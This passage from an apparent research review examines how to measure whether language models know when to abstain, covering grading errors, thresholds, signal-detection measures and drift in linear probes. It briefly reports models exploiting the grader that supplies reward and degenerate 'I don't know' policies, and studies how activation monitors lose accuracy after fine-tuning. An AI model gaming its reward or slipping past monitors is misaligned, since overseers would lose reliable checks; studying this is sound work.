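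Fine-tuning with the "don't know" marker had a smaller effect, in the other direction. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* reports 29.8% of answers right on HaluEval when the marker is ignored, compared with 31.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The corresponding figures were 18.5% and 20.4% on MedQA, and 62.6% and 62.7% on SciQ. The 1.2-point gap on HaluEval is within sampling error for its 2,000 test questions.

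The choice of test questions can determine whether training appears to raise or lower accuracy. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that its reinforcement learning raised the 3-billion-parameter base model's accuracy on answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested the same model on questions with retrieved documents, which Abstain-R1's training had not used, and found that accuracy fell from 49.1% to 44.9%.

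*DeclineCraft* found much larger drops for another method, Trust-Align, from 49.1% to 22.7% in a 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.9% to 24.5% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Trust-Align teaches a model to abstain whenever the documents don't contain the answer, whereas the benchmark also accepts answers from memory. The trained models attempted fewer of the answerable questions, so they may still have been able to produce many of the missing answers, but measuring how many would require forcing them to answer.

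### Why the labels must be new

GeoDe's evaluation uses labels from before training, because An and colleagues define "known" questions by the starting model's answers. When the trained model abstains, this counts as a mistake on known questions and a success on all others, even if training has changed which questions the model can answer.

In the hypothetical example below, the starting model got 600 of 1,000 test questions right. Models C and D are trained versions of it, and each abstains on 300 questions. Model C has learned the answers to 120 of the questions on which it abstains. Apart from those 120, both models would get the same questions right as the starting model.

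| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions on questions the starting model got wrong | 240 | 210 |
| Reliability score with the starting model's labels | 75 | 68 |
| Abstentions where the trained model's forced answer is wrong | 120 | 210 |
| Reliability score with fresh labels | 54 | 68 |

Of model C's 300 abstentions, 180 withhold an answer that would have been right, compared with 90 for model D. With the old labels, however, model C looks better.

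The change is probably smaller in GeoDe's own tests, because the test questions weren't in the training data. All the methods are also scored against the same set of old labels, so the comparison between them is biased only if they change the model's answers differently. They might, because GeoDe and Probe-Tuning, unlike R-Tuning, train on the reference answers to some questions the starting model got wrong, which may teach the model new facts.

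An and colleagues also used different prompts, giving the starting model six examples of direct answers but the trained models three examples of answers and three of abstentions. Some of the apparent change between "known" and answered could therefore come from the prompt.

The calculation by Zhang and colleagues has the same weakness. A TruthRL model gives no answer when it abstains, so they judge those abstentions by the starting model's answers. On this basis, 84.3% of abstentions withheld an error. But when they trained the same models for accuracy alone, accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points. If TruthRL also taught its models some of the answers they withhold, the true share is below 84.3%.

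### Grader error

The grader decides which cell each answer goes in. Zhang and colleagues checked theirs, the open model gpt-oss-20b, against human judgments of 300 outputs and found 91% agreement. It rejected 25 right answers and accepted only one output that wasn't right. (The remaining disagreement confused a wrong answer with an abstention.)

A grader that rejects the same share of right answers everywhere lowers measured accuracy but doesn't make random abstention look skillful. For example, model B's abstentions in the first section were no better than random. If the grader rejects a tenth of all model B's right answers, 46% of the model's abstentions appear to withhold an error, but 46% of all its answers also appear wrong.

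Unequal grading errors distort the result more. Forced answers may contain more hedging, and a strict grader may mark hedged answers wrong. Suppose the grader rejects a tenth of the right forced answers where model B abstained, but none of the right answers the model gave freely. Then 46% of the abstentions appear to withhold an error, compared with 42% of all answers, which makes the model seem to have some discrimination. A human check should therefore sample from all four cells.

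Exact text matching was the least reliable of the three automatic graders that *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* compared with one human annotator on HaluEval. It agreed with the annotator on 63% of answers, while a measure of word overlap agreed on 82% and a language model on 93%. Park and colleagues used exact matching for their forced answers. In their main results, replacing it with a language-model judge raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 47.2% to 57.4%, so more than 10.9% of the withheld answers may have been right.

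Agreement between two automatic graders is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since both graders can make the same mistake. An and colleagues graded GeoDe's answers with one language model, then with another. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.91 and 0.96 on three datasets and 0.83 on SciQ. Some SciQ questions have several valid answers but only one reference, so either grader can mark a right answer wrong.

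A model can learn to exploit the mistakes of the grader that supplies its training reward, so Zhang and colleagues used a different model to grade the test. They also left out questions for which any of the compared methods failed to produce a usable answer. Most of these failures came from models before training, and counting them as errors would have made the training look better.

### Overlap and sample size

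A model can appear to recognize what it doesn't know because the test questions were in its training data. Zhang and colleagues removed from their probe's fitting data any question whose text also appeared in the validation or test set, ignoring small differences in form. This filter misses questions about the same fact in different words. If training pairs "Who designed this bridge?" with "I don't know", the model may also abstain on a test question about the name of the bridge's architect. Splitting the data by fact or subject is safer than splitting it by question.

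The number of test questions limits what the four counts can show. If a model gets 87% of 60 answers right, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13/60), or about 9 points either way. With 600 answers it is under 3 points. Detecting a rise from 80% to 87% with 80% probability takes about 440 answers from each model, if the two sets of answers are independent.

The abstentions are usually the smaller group, so their margin of error is wider. On Bamboogle, one of 18 forced answers was right, which is 5.6%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 26%. Park and colleagues give this figure the same weight in their 10.9% average as the result on TriviaQA, even though TriviaQA has thousands of questions.

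### A lower abstention rate in a multimodal model

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Jinyuan Zhang, 2026) tests an abstention probe before and after further training of the model that supplies the answers. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answers multiple-choice questions about images. Nearly half of the test questions are unanswerable, either because the right option is missing or because the options or the image don't fit the question. For these, the correct choice is "none of the above" or an equivalent option.

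A linear probe uses the scores the model assigns to each possible first token of its answer to predict whether the question is answerable, so it isn't a correctness probe. If the probe score is below a threshold, the system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". The stricter of two settings uses the highest threshold that loses no right answers on a separate calibration set. The looser one may lose right answers on up to 0.5% of the answerable questions in that set.

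Zhang fitted this system to the original model, fine-tuned the model on 677 answerable questions, and then fitted the system again.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answerable questions, no probe | 86.72% | 87.22% |
| Correct abstention, no probe | 56.43% | 54.63% |
| Correct abstention, probe with no calibration losses | 67.85% | 61.94% |
| Correct abstention, probe with losses up to 0.5% | 80.56% | 74.05% |

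Correct abstention is the share of unanswerable questions on which the system chooses "none of the above". With the strict threshold, it fell by 5.9 points after fine-tuning. The model's own rate fell by 1.8 points, and the probe's contribution fell by 4.1, from 11.4 points to 7.3.

Zhang refitted both the probe and the threshold, so a frozen probe can't explain the fall in correct abstention. Fine-tuning may have made the two kinds of question harder to separate, or it may have shifted the scores so that the calibration rule produced a more cautious threshold. Under the strict rule, one right answer with an unusually low score can pull the threshold down. On the test questions, the system lost two right answers before fine-tuning and none after, which fits a more cautious threshold. But correct abstention also fell by 6.5 points under the looser rule, so a single low-scoring answer probably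 doesn't explain the whole fall.

The drop may also come from reusing data, since fine-tuning and the probe used the same 677 answerable questions. The model's scores on questions it has trained on may differ from its scores on new ones, so a probe fitted to the trained questions may work less well on new ones. Jinyuan Zhang lists ranking, calibration and reused data as explanations that the experiment doesn't separate, and suggests comparing the score distributions on the training and calibration sets. There was also only one fine-tuning run, and another might have given a different drop.

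The unit of counting also matters for the small gain in accuracy. Fine-tuning corrected 57 answers and made 29 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 28 out of 5,626. If all the answers were independent, this gain would be about three standard errors above zero. But the questions come in groups that share images, and the 57 corrected answers belong to only 28 groups. When Zhang resampled whole groups instead of single answers, the interval for the net gain included zero.

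Zhang then froze the models and thresholds and tested them on 228 new groups of questions about science diagrams, after excluding near-copies of earlier images. The fine-tuned model's correct-abstention rate on these questions was only 21.7% without the probe. With the strict threshold it was 41.8%, and the system lost no right answers. Training the model itself to abstain made it lose 140 right answers out of 5,626 answerable questions on the first set, but only 4 out of 912 on the second.

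The gold labels show that correct abstention fell after fine-tuning, but not why. The same applies to a correctness probe. Model B's four counts record only answers and abstentions, so they would be the same whether training had removed the information about correctness from the model's activations or left it there unused.

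## Better discrimination or only a moved threshold

Raising the confidence threshold at which a model answers usually increases the share of its answers that are right, even if the model is no better at recognizing which questions it knows. Suppose a model's confidence is normally distributed with variance 1, with a mean of 1 on questions where its forced answer is right and 0 where it is wrong. The difference in confidence between a random right answer and a random wrong one then has mean 1 and variance 2, so the AUROC is Φ(1/√2), or about 0.76, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The table applies four thresholds to 1,000 questions, of which the model would get 600 right if forced to answer them all.

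| Threshold | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Abstentions that withhold an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 586 | 337 | 92% | 64% | 82% |
| 0 | 505 | 200 | 70% | 72% | 68% |
| 1 | 300 | 63 | 36% | 83% | 53% |
| 2 | 95 | 9 | 10% | 91% | 44% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 increases accuracy on answered questions from 72% to 83% and cuts coverage from 70% to 36%, while the AUROC stays at 0.76. The values in the last column fall as the threshold rises because a more cautious model withholds more answers that would have been right. So neither percentage can be used to fairly compare models with different coverage.

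A small change in wording can cause a shift of this size. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told them to abstain if their probability of being right was below 75%. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 points.

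### Equal coverage and the whole curve

Zhang and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Measured over all questions, the first has a lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%), but the second gives far more right answers (72% against about 5%). The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so the two should be compared at the same coverage.

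In the threshold example, suppose training moves the two means 2 apart instead of 1, which raises the AUROC to 0.92. With a threshold of 0.4, the trained model answers 70% of the questions and gets 80% of those right. At the same coverage, the untrained model gets only 72% right, so training has gained 8 points. The untrained model reaches 83% with a threshold of 1, but it answers fewer questions at that threshold.

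A model trained to abstain has only one coverage, the share of questions it answers, so comparisons usually adjust the other method to match. Zhang and colleagues did this for TruthRL by using an external confidence score to withhold the same number of the starting model's answers. When the score was the probability of the answer's words, 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. A stronger score, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, reached 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers. Zhang and colleagues then trained the starting models for accuracy alone and used a correctness probe to withhold answers. At the same coverage, these models had an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average, and a lower rate in 17 of 27 comparisons.

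The same check works within one model. Moon asked each model in a separate chat whether its answer was correct, and used the probability of "correct" as a score. For every 100 abstentions, the models withheld 6.8 more right answers than abstaining by this score would have at the same coverage (95% interval 1.2 to 12.2). Their decisions did no worse than a second score, which came from asking the models in advance whether they knew the answer. Moon cautions that such comparisons depended on the grader and on how the analysis treated answers that changed between prompts.

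A comparison at one coverage may not hold at another, so it helps to plot accuracy against coverage for every threshold. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives an example from TriviaQA. When the models answer every question, Gemma-2-9B gets 62.7% right and Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 58.4%. When each answers only the half on which it is most confident, Llama gets 82.8% right and Gemma 80.1%. Llama also has the higher AUROC, at 0.83 against 0.76.

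The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number. Risk is the share of given answers that are wrong, so a lower AURC is better. But the AURC also depends on the model's accuracy. With 40% errors, ranking the answers at random gives 0.40, and even a perfect ranking gives 0.09, because any coverage above 60% must include some errors. A model that became more accurate but no better at ranking its answers would therefore also lower its AURC.

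The AUROC of confidence against correctness doesn't depend directly on the share of right answers, but it can rise because the errors have become easier to spot. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), Cacioli raised the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in word choice, from 0.1 to 2.0. AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 in all six combinations of model and dataset, while accuracy fell. For Llama-3-8B-Base on TriviaQA, accuracy dropped from 59% to 34%. Cacioli attributes the higher AUROC to a wider spread of answer probabilities, not to better knowledge. The automatic grader in that experiment missed about 30% of right answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* used corrected grades and a narrower range of temperatures, and found a marked rise in AUROC only for Llama-3-8B-Base.

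Grading errors can also reverse a comparison between models. Earlier versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reported that Mistral-7B, the least accurate of four models, had the most informative confidence. The grader had missed many right answers inside longer sentences, and Mistral-7B wrote more of those than the other models did. Cacioli withdrew the finding after correcting the grades, which raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43% to 56%, lowered its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.79, and moved it from first place to third.

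### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates how well an observer distinguishes two states (sensitivity) from how readily the observer reports one of them (criterion). For abstention, let H, the hit rate, be the share of right forced answers that the model chooses to give. Let F, the false-alarm rate, be the share of wrong forced answers that it chooses to give. With z as the inverse of Φ, the two measures are

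d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Because this d′ concerns a judgment about one's own answers, psychologists call it type-2 d′. Type-1 d′ measures performance on the task itself.

In the threshold example, a threshold of 0 gives H = 0.84 and F = 0.50, so d′ = 1 and c = −0.5. Raising the threshold to 1 gives H = 0.50 and F = 0.16, so d′ stays at 1 and c rises to +0.5. The two models in the first section agreed equally well with a probe, but d′ is 1.95 for model A and 0 for model B.

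Simple agreement between self-assessment and correctness does not separate discrimination from threshold, as d′ does. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), Park, Meyerson and colleagues asked models factual questions and, separately, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's self-assessment was correct 90.7% of the time, the highest of three commercial models. But the model got 92.7% of the questions right, so replying "yes" every time would have scored higher. Its d′ was 0.68, the lowest of the three.

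Type-2 d′ does not depend on the threshold only if confidence is normally distributed with the same variance for right and wrong answers. In four models, Cacioli estimated the ratio of the standard deviation for wrong answers to that for right answers at between 0.78 and 1.18. If the ratio in the threshold example were 0.78 instead of 1, with the same means and a variance of 1 for wrong answers, moving the threshold from 0 to 1 would raise d′ from 0.78 to 1.00 without changing the order of the confidences. A gain in d′ from yes-or-no replies is therefore more convincing if AUROC rises too.

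### Meta-d′ and open-ended questions

Type-2 d′ and AUROC tend to be higher when the task is easier. Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the type-1 d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual type-1 d′ gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information available for the task, and a lower value means they reflect only part of it.

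*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) recommends this correction for two-choice tasks. It tested three models on three such tasks, including judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. Across the nine model-task combinations, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with type-1 d′. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, AUROC differed between tasks but the M-ratio did not differ significantly, so the AUROC differences may mostly reflect how hard the tasks were.

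Open-ended questions don't offer two choices, so there is no type-1 d′ to divide meta-d′ by to get the M-ratio. Some researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two choices. Cacioli objects that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which keeps the M-ratio near 1 by construction. Any remaining deviation from 1 mostly reflects unequal variances. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that meta-d′ was designed for two-choice tasks and that its assumptions may fail elsewhere.

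*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how unstable the ratio can be. Cacioli tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 TriviaQA questions twice, once with 16 bits per weight and once compressed to about 5 bits per weight.

| Domain | M-ratio, compressed | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, compressed | AUROC, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
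| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

Arts moves from last place to first when the domains are ranked by M-ratio, and the rank correlation between the formats is −0.2. AUROC ranks the domains identically in both formats. That match is partly luck, because there are only four domains and three of the 16-bit AUROCs are within 0.012 of each other. But the M-ratio is clearly prone to instability because it divides by a small, noisy d′, which in arts fell from 0.89 to 0.56 between formats.

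Cacioli also tried to improve the model's self-monitoring in science by training it to be more confident in its right answers. The gap between the average confidence of right and wrong answers doubled, from 0.076 to 0.152, but meta-d′ did not improve. A wider gap doesn't make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart if the spread within each group grows as well. For example, doubling every confidence value doubles the gap but leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged.

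### A reported gain in discrimination

Park, Meyerson and colleagues tried to improve discrimination itself. Their method, ESMA, makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the weights toward the changes that scored well. Each copy answers a TriviaQA question in one prompt and says whether it knows the answer in another. It earns 2 points for a right answer with "yes", 1 for a right answer with "no", 1 for a wrong answer with "no", and 0 for a wrong answer with "yes". When the researchers rewarded only accurate self-assessment and not right answers, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every question, which made "no" the correct self-assessment every time.

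The table gives results before and after training for three sizes of Qwen2.5. AUROC uses the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the confidence score.

| Model | Accuracy | Type-2 d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 42.9% → 41.9% | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.67 → 0.75 |
| 3B | 35.7% → 51.2% | 0.29 → 1.02 | 0.60 → 0.75 |
| 7B | 50.4% → 60.7% | 0.64 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.75 |

A moved threshold can't explain the rise in AUROC. In the two larger models, training also changed many of the answers, so some of the gain may come from having different errors to detect. The 1.5B model is the clearest case because its accuracy barely changed.

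Even there, d′ overstates the improvement. If confidence is normally distributed with equal variances, an AUROC of 0.67 corresponds to a d′ of √2 × z(0.67), or about 0.63, and 0.75 corresponds to about 0.96. The gain in ranking is then 0.33, less than half the reported 0.73. The rest would come from "yes" and "no" replies that better reflect the information already present in the model's output probabilities. For the 3B and 7B models, the two ways of calculating d′ roughly agree both before and after training.

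Several controls test whether the model merely learned the training format or the patterns of one dataset. Without further training, the 1.5B model's d′ rose from 0.30 to 1.12 on FreebaseQA, from 0.19 to 0.79 on Natural Questions and from 0.39 to 0.66 on WebQuestions. It also rose by 0.14 to 0.21 in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, though the model got at most 10% of those questions right. In another control, a single prompt allowed the model to reply "I don't know", which training had never used. Its choice to answer or abstain then matched correctness on 65% of questions, up from 52%. For the 3B model, agreement rose from 60% to 78%. These percentages are raw agreement, so they can also change with accuracy or the threshold.

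In another control, Park, Meyerson and colleagues checked whether the model was just saying "yes" to whatever sounded familiar. They taught the 1.5B model facts from fictional stories and then applied ESMA using only TriviaQA. Type-2 d′ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while accuracy stayed at about 51%. But agreement between self-assessment and correctness fell from 53.9% to 49.0%. At 51.1% accuracy, a model that always replied "no" would have 48.9% agreement. If these figures come from the same replies, the model said "no" to nearly every question, and the d′ of 0.65 is based on very few "yes" replies. The AUROC would be a better test here.

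The same problem affects a comparison with R-Tuning. R-Tuning raised average precision, the measure it aims to improve, from 15% to 93%, while type-2 d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. The tuned model was right on 21.2% of questions, so always replying "no" would give 78.8% agreement. Its actual agreement was 78.5%. A d′ based on so few "yes" replies is weak evidence that R-Tuning damaged discrimination, but the result does show that a model trained to express doubt in one format may respond very differently to a direct question about what it knows.

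### Inferring limits from refusal probabilities

In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim from weaker measurements. They sampled ten answers to each question about an image and labeled the question "known" if the model got at least seven right. They then trained LLaVA-1.5 models to prefer refusals on unknown questions and right answers on known ones. To look for a change inside the 7-billion-parameter model, they measured the average log-probability it assigned to "I don't know".

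| Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | −0.80 | −0.63 |
| Known | −0.88 | −0.76 |

Song and colleagues take the higher value for unknown questions after training as proof that the model has internalized the limits of its knowledge. But the value was already higher for unknown questions before training, and training made refusal more likely for both groups. The value rose by 0.17 for unknown questions and 0.12 for known ones, so a general shift toward refusing could explain most of the rise. The difference between the groups did grow, from 0.08 to 0.13, but whether that improves discrimination depends on how much the values vary within each group, and the paper gives only averages. The paper also reports perplexity, which adds no information because it is the exponential of the negative log-probability.

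The model's replies are better evidence. When the prompt did not invite refusals, refusals of unknown questions rose from 1.8% to 14.1% of all questions, while correct answers stayed at about 46%. Random refusals would have lowered the share of correct answers, unless training also corrected enough wrong answers to offset the loss. Measuring the AUROC of the refusal probability, with fresh labels for the trained model, would test the claim more directly.

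### Good ranking behind a bad threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show how much a model's behavior can change when only a threshold moves. They gave Qwen3-0.6B premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model replied YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

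Before choosing a word, a language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The researchers subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES to get a margin. When the model must choose between the two words, it picks YES if the margin is above zero. The margin had an AUROC of 0.887, so it usually ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones. But its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and all 1,200 values were positive.

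The repair is to reply YES only if the margin exceeds a single threshold, τ. The conclusions came from 30 logical structures, and the researchers fitted τ on 29 and tested it on the other, repeating this for each structure. With τ at about 2.93, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, which is close to the most any threshold could achieve. Under the equal-variance normal model, an AUROC of 0.887 corresponds to a d′ of 1.71, and the best possible accuracy on a balanced test is Φ(1.71/2), or 80%. Setting τ to the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, worked equally well.

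Showing the model four worked examples had much the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%, while AUROC changed only from 0.880 to 0.893. Training a model to abstain could similarly shift the margin between answering and "I don't know", greatly improving its behavior with little change in its ability to rank questions.

The offset also explains most of the differences in accuracy between prompts. Across 90 combinations of five models, different wordings and answer labels, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The quality of the ranking varied much less.

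A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.964, so the output lost some information that the activations contained. In larger models, the gap between the probe and the output almost vanished. The probe isn't a correctness probe, because it predicted whether the conclusion was valid, not whether the model's own answer was right.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
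| Accuracy, choice limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's low score for free replies has a different cause. In 113 of its 1,200 replies, it wrote neither YES nor NO.

Villuri and colleagues use these measurements to distinguish three reasons for behavior at chance level. If the margin ranks well, the threshold is wrong, and changing that one number can fix the problem. If the margin ranks at chance but a probe does well, the information is in the activations but doesn't reach the output. If both do badly, a linear probe has nothing to recover. They tested the last case with descriptions of an ant moving on a grid. The wrong endpoints were the right endpoints of other paths, so an endpoint alone gave no clue to whether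 it was correct. On long paths, the AUROC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, it was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe.

Sometimes a new threshold can't help because the ranking has flipped. When the prompt replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. The fitted τ also transferred poorly to prompts with a very different offset. These results come from artificial tasks in English and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Part of the probe's success came from the plausibility of the conclusion, since a probe given no premises still reached 0.82.

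The paper's other main finding is that flawed labels can make a probe seem to predict correctness. When the models wrote their own conclusions, the researchers first graded them by keyword overlap. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.856 on logical structures outside the fitting data, but ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, reached 0.870. Keyword overlap partly measures an answer's appearance, so anything that tracks appearance will seem to predict correctness. Testing on new structures didn't expose this problem because the same rule had labeled those answers too. Two language-model judges then regraded the answers, and the share marked strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With the new labels, the visible features reached 0.947 for the 4B model, while the probe reached only 0.818.

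## Comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one

Comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one helps show whether a model's activations still separate right answers from wrong ones. The frozen probe tests whether the direction found before training still works, and the refitted probe tests whether any linear direction does. Gold labels can show that the model's abstentions have stopped following its errors, but not whether its activations still carry this distinction.

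### The procedure

1. Before training, fit a probe to the original model, using gold labels for its forced answers. Save the weights, threshold, layer, token position and any scaling of the activations.
2. After training, put new questions to the trained model, obtain forced answers and grade them.
3. Record the trained model's activations on these questions at the same layer and token, using the ordinary prompt, which allows abstention.
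4. Split the questions into two parts by subject, and fit a new probe on the first part.
5. Score the second part with both probes. For each, compute the AUROC, the accuracy at its threshold and the average score.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with the original model and its own answers.

Step 6 supplies the starting values and corrects for sample size. GeoDe fitted its probe on 10,000 questions. A probe refitted on 500 would probably do worse even if training had not changed the model, and the shortfall would look like lost information. Fitting a second probe to the original model on the same 500 questions shows how much of the shortfall comes from the smaller sample.

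The choice of layer should not depend on the trained model's test results. In one run by Bottman and Oblomkov, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.916 at the layer they had chosen using the original model, but 0.990 at the layer where it scored highest. Reporting only the second figure would have hidden most of the change.

Small test sets can also hide a change. With 600 right and 400 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of about 0.03 either way. With 60 right and 40 wrong, the margin is more than 0.08. Because both probes score the same questions, researchers can estimate a margin for the difference in AUROC by resampling the questions many times and recomputing the difference each time.

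### Reading the results

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC and scores hold | AUROC holds | The old direction still works | Check the abstentions against gold labels |
| AUROC holds, scores shift | AUROC holds | The scores have moved but the ranking has not | Recalibrate the threshold |
| AUROC falls | AUROC holds | Drift | Realign the activations or switch to the refitted probe |
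| AUROC falls | AUROC falls | Less information that a linear probe can decode | Try a more flexible probe, and check whether the errors have changed |
| AUROC falls, average score rises | Holds or falls | Decoupling | Stop treating a higher score as progress |
| Any result | AUROC rises | More decodable information, or a visible plan to abstain | Compare with the model's own output scores and abstentions |

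Drift can lower a frozen probe's AUROC while leaving a refitted probe's unchanged. Suppose the activations of right and wrong answers have means 2 apart, with a variance of 1 in every direction. A probe along the line between the means has an AUROC of Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. If training turns that line by 60 degrees, the means are only 2 × cos 60°, or 1, apart along the old direction, and the frozen probe's AUROC falls to 0.76. At 90 degrees it falls to 0.5. The refitted probe's AUROC stays at 0.92 in both cases.

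The most misleading case is a high average score with a poor AUROC. Suppose the average frozen score rises from 0.60 to 0.90 while accuracy stays at 60% and the AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.55. More questions pass the threshold, so the model seems to know more, but the score barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The Countdown runs came close to this. A refitted probe could show whether correctness is still decodable in such a model, but either way the old score is useless as a measure of knowledge.

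The AUROCs of both the frozen and refitted probes can fall even if the model hasn't lost information. Suppose the original model makes 400 errors. The probe separates 200 of them perfectly from right answers and can't distinguish the other 200, so its AUROC is 0.75. If training corrects the 200 detectable errors, only the undetectable ones remain and the AUROC drops to 0.5. Comparing the probes on questions that the model got right both before and after training, or wrong both times, helps to reveal this.

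### Drift after fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often routine changes to a model spoil a frozen probe. Duan fitted linear probes to Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, whether the stakes are high, whether it contains personal information, and whether it is unsafe or only resembles an unsafe request.

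The updates were either quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, or fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) or QLoRA. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, which can stay separate or be merged into the original ones, and QLoRA does the same on a quantized model. Duan tested each probe at six layers and fitted it on five subsamples of the data. Each of the 2,520 cells is one combination of model, property, update, layer and subsample.

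| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

There is less independent evidence than the number of cells suggests. The 720 cells for separate LoRA come from only three fine-tuning runs on each of two models, and the merged versions repeat those runs almost exactly. Still, the gap between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models.

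How well a probe holds up depends as much on the property it detects as on the update. Large drops occurred in 57% of the cells for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for truly unsafe requests. The probe for truly unsafe requests was stable even though some of the fine-tuning targeted refusals, so training a behavior doesn't necessarily spoil a probe for a closely related property.

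None of the four probes predicts whether the model's answer is correct, so these rates can't be carried over to correctness probes. In a check on 12 cells, probes on the response lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt. This difference may matter for probes that read the answer as well as the question.

Duan also refitted probes in 42 cells, recovering a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. At that rate, a probe that fell from 0.85 to 0.75 would return to 0.848. This is consistent with drift, although some cells may still have lost much of the information.

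*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared probe directions in Qwen3-0.6B and a public version of it that had gone through reinforcement learning on school mathematics. The test used 200 prompts that call for reasoning and 200 that call for recalling a fact. A probe fitted to each model separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00, but the cosine between the two probes' directions averaged only 0.445 over the 28 layers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular ones.

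The activations for the same prompt also moved, especially in later layers. The cosine distance between them was 0.013 at the first layer and 0.511 at the last. GeoDe's probe reads the last layer, so a frozen copy of it may be especially exposed to drift.

However, Nabi tested each probe only on its own model, and a low cosine doesn't prove that the old probe would fail on the new model. When two groups lie far apart, many directions separate them. Within the original model, two methods found directions with a cosine of only about 0.75 in some layers where both worked almost perfectly. The two groups were also easy to tell apart from their words alone, so the fact that this distinction survived is weak evidence that subtler ones would.

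Frozen probes can also keep working after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, another paper that Bottman and Oblomkov cite, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts. Both frozen and refitted probes then separated answerable from unanswerable questions in another dataset, FalseQA, with a high AUROC across the layers. Only 60 further training updates on "I don't know" examples restored much of the model's lost tendency to admit ignorance. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to express ignorance but not its ability to recognize it.

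The probe evidence for that conclusion is indirect. The unanswerable questions in FalseQA contain false premises, so a probe may detect that a question is odd without detecting a gap in this model's knowledge.

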